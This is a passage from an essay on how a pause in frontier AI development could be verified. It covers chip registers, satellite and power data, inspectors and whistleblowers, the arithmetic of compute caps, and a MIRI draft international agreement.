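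OpenAI broke no promise here, because it had never promised to stop for a set time. It also said publicly that it expected to "hit pause" again. In early September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### Ways of checking

Most of the tools that people have proposed for checking a pause watch chips, buildings or people.

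| Means of checking | Limit it could help confirm | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | How many chips anyone keeps in one place | What the chips are doing; whether the register is complete |
| Reports of large runs | A cap on training compute, if the reports are honest | Runs that nobody reports |
| Satellite images and power data | A ban on building or operating very large data centres | Whether a working site is training models or serving customers |
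| Inspectors in data centres | A cap on training compute at the sites they visit | Sites that nobody has declared |
| Embedded evaluators | A company's own promise, such as a start date or a waiting period | Work outside the records they can see |
| Whistleblowers | Almost any limit, including one on research | Whether silence means that nothing is wrong |

A chip register is feasible because AI chips are expensive, specialised and produced through a concentrated supply chain. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think governments could track new chips from the factory but would have to search for those already sold. They argue that registering only new chips is not enough, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total. If a register covered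 99% of ten million chips, anyone who gathered the remaining 100,000 in one place could complete a training run of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

Satellite images and power data would help find a large site missing from the register, but would be nearly useless for checking a delay like Anthropic's.

Inspectors would start by finding out whether chips are running finished models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues expect this to require continuing physical access to the chips, at least until someone develops reliable, tamper-resistant monitoring built into them. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction harder because the model spends much of its training generating answers, as it does for customers. An inspector would therefore also need to know whether the model's weights were changing.

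The methods work better together. If a register shows that a company has 100,000 chips at one site, power data show that the chips are in use, and the company has reported no large training run, inspectors know where to look. An embedded evaluator or a whistleblower could then tell them what satellite images can't show, such as whether a run due to start in January began in December.

### Why a cap on large runs is easier to check

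A large training run needs a lot of chips, electricity and money, all of which leave traces. The higher the cap, the more of these someone needs to break it. The table below assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 90 days, and uses Scher and colleagues' price of about $500,000 for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

| Cap on training compute | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days | Cost of the chips |
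|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (Scher and colleagues' draft agreement) | About 320 | $10 million |
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (estimate for GPT-4) | About 6,400 | $200 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (threshold in American state laws) | About 32,000 | $1 billion |

A low cap would do more to hold AI back, but it is harder to enforce, because thousands of organisations could afford 320 chips and very few could afford 32,000.

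A limit on research would give outsiders much less to observe, because researchers can often test an idea on a few chips and the result may be a page of notes. An observer would also have to judge what each experiment was for, which is hard because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

A compute cap is easier to check than a capability limit because an observer only has to count operations. To check a capability limit, the observer has to wait until the model exists and then use a test that everybody accepts.

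The AI Futures Project's preferred limit, a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research, falls somewhere in between. Inspectors could count the chips, but they would have to separate research from serving customers, and Lifland wants the cap to cover far more than the few largest runs.

### A draft agreement between governments

Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a full international agreement that uses nearly all these methods. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council, which could later admit other powers. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another GPT-4, which took about 20 times the permitted compute. Even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about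 four times the limit.

Under the rule, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. At the chip speed assumed in the table, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10²². The rule is therefore much better at preventing forbidden runs than at making people seek approval for medium-sized ones.

Intelligence agencies and police in the member countries would look for existing chips by following sales records, monitoring power use, making surprise inspections and listening to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so the draft lets each of them check independently. Inspectors would also make sure that approved runs used only approved training methods, since a new method would suggest that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

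The draft sets out penalties for a country that breaks the rules or develops superintelligence outside the agreement. Members would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and, if those failed, could use other means to disrupt the work. Members would also restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that had not joined. The halt would last until alignment researchers had spent years successfully solving problems and agreed that their methods worked, which could take decades.

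The scheme resembles nuclear arms control in relying on scarce goods, a small number of suppliers and large sites. But nuclear inspectors can distinguish ordinary reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring how highly enriched the uranium is. A chip is physically the same whether it is used to serve customers or to train a forbidden model, so inspectors have to monitor how chips are used as well as count them. A trained model is also much easier to copy than a warhead, so inspectors who watch a country delete a secretly trained model can't be sure that no other copy exists.

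Scher and colleagues concede that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. In September 2026, President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information on AI dangers, but afterwards told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", as Condon reports. Under an agreement to halt, the United States would also lose its lead in AI, and inspections might expose secrets. Scher and colleagues accept both drawbacks and propose starting with less demanding steps, such as measures to build confidence and transparency between governments.

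Inspections can reveal cheating, but they can't stop a government from openly leaving the agreement. Because the draft lets countries keep their chips, that government might be able to build dangerous AI quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if members instead dismantled their chips and chip factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the weaker restriction so that people could keep using today's AI.

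Better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed to reach a given level of capability by about a factor of three each year. To keep the same control over what people can build, governments would have to lower the limit of 16 unmonitored chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three. A breakthrough could reduce the compute needed much faster. The transformer design behind today's language models provided about two years' worth of this progress by itself.

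The draft therefore bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence, even though a research ban is much harder to verify than a compute cap. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. This is close to the surveillance of researchers that Matthew Barnett warned about in 2023. Scher and colleagues answer that without an agreement, one to ten people might control superintelligence, which would be a greater threat to freedom. That is a good answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it gives someone who thinks it is distant little reason to accept the surveillance.

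The draft concentrates on training and assumes that members would halt development before AI could substantially automate its own improvement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that after that point, governments would also need to control how people use finished models, which would be more invasive. In its November study of Anthropic, METR attributed most of the company's recent acceleration to AI, which suggests that the point is getting closer. Inspectors who found a data centre full of chips running a finished model would then need to know whether it was serving customers or being used to develop the next model.

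A six-month pause would need much less verification. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, they would cut it by a factor of only 1.7 in six months, so a cap on large training runs could achieve most of the pause's aim without a ban on research. But governments could hardly set up a chip register and agree on inspectors in six months, so they would have to do both before the pause began.
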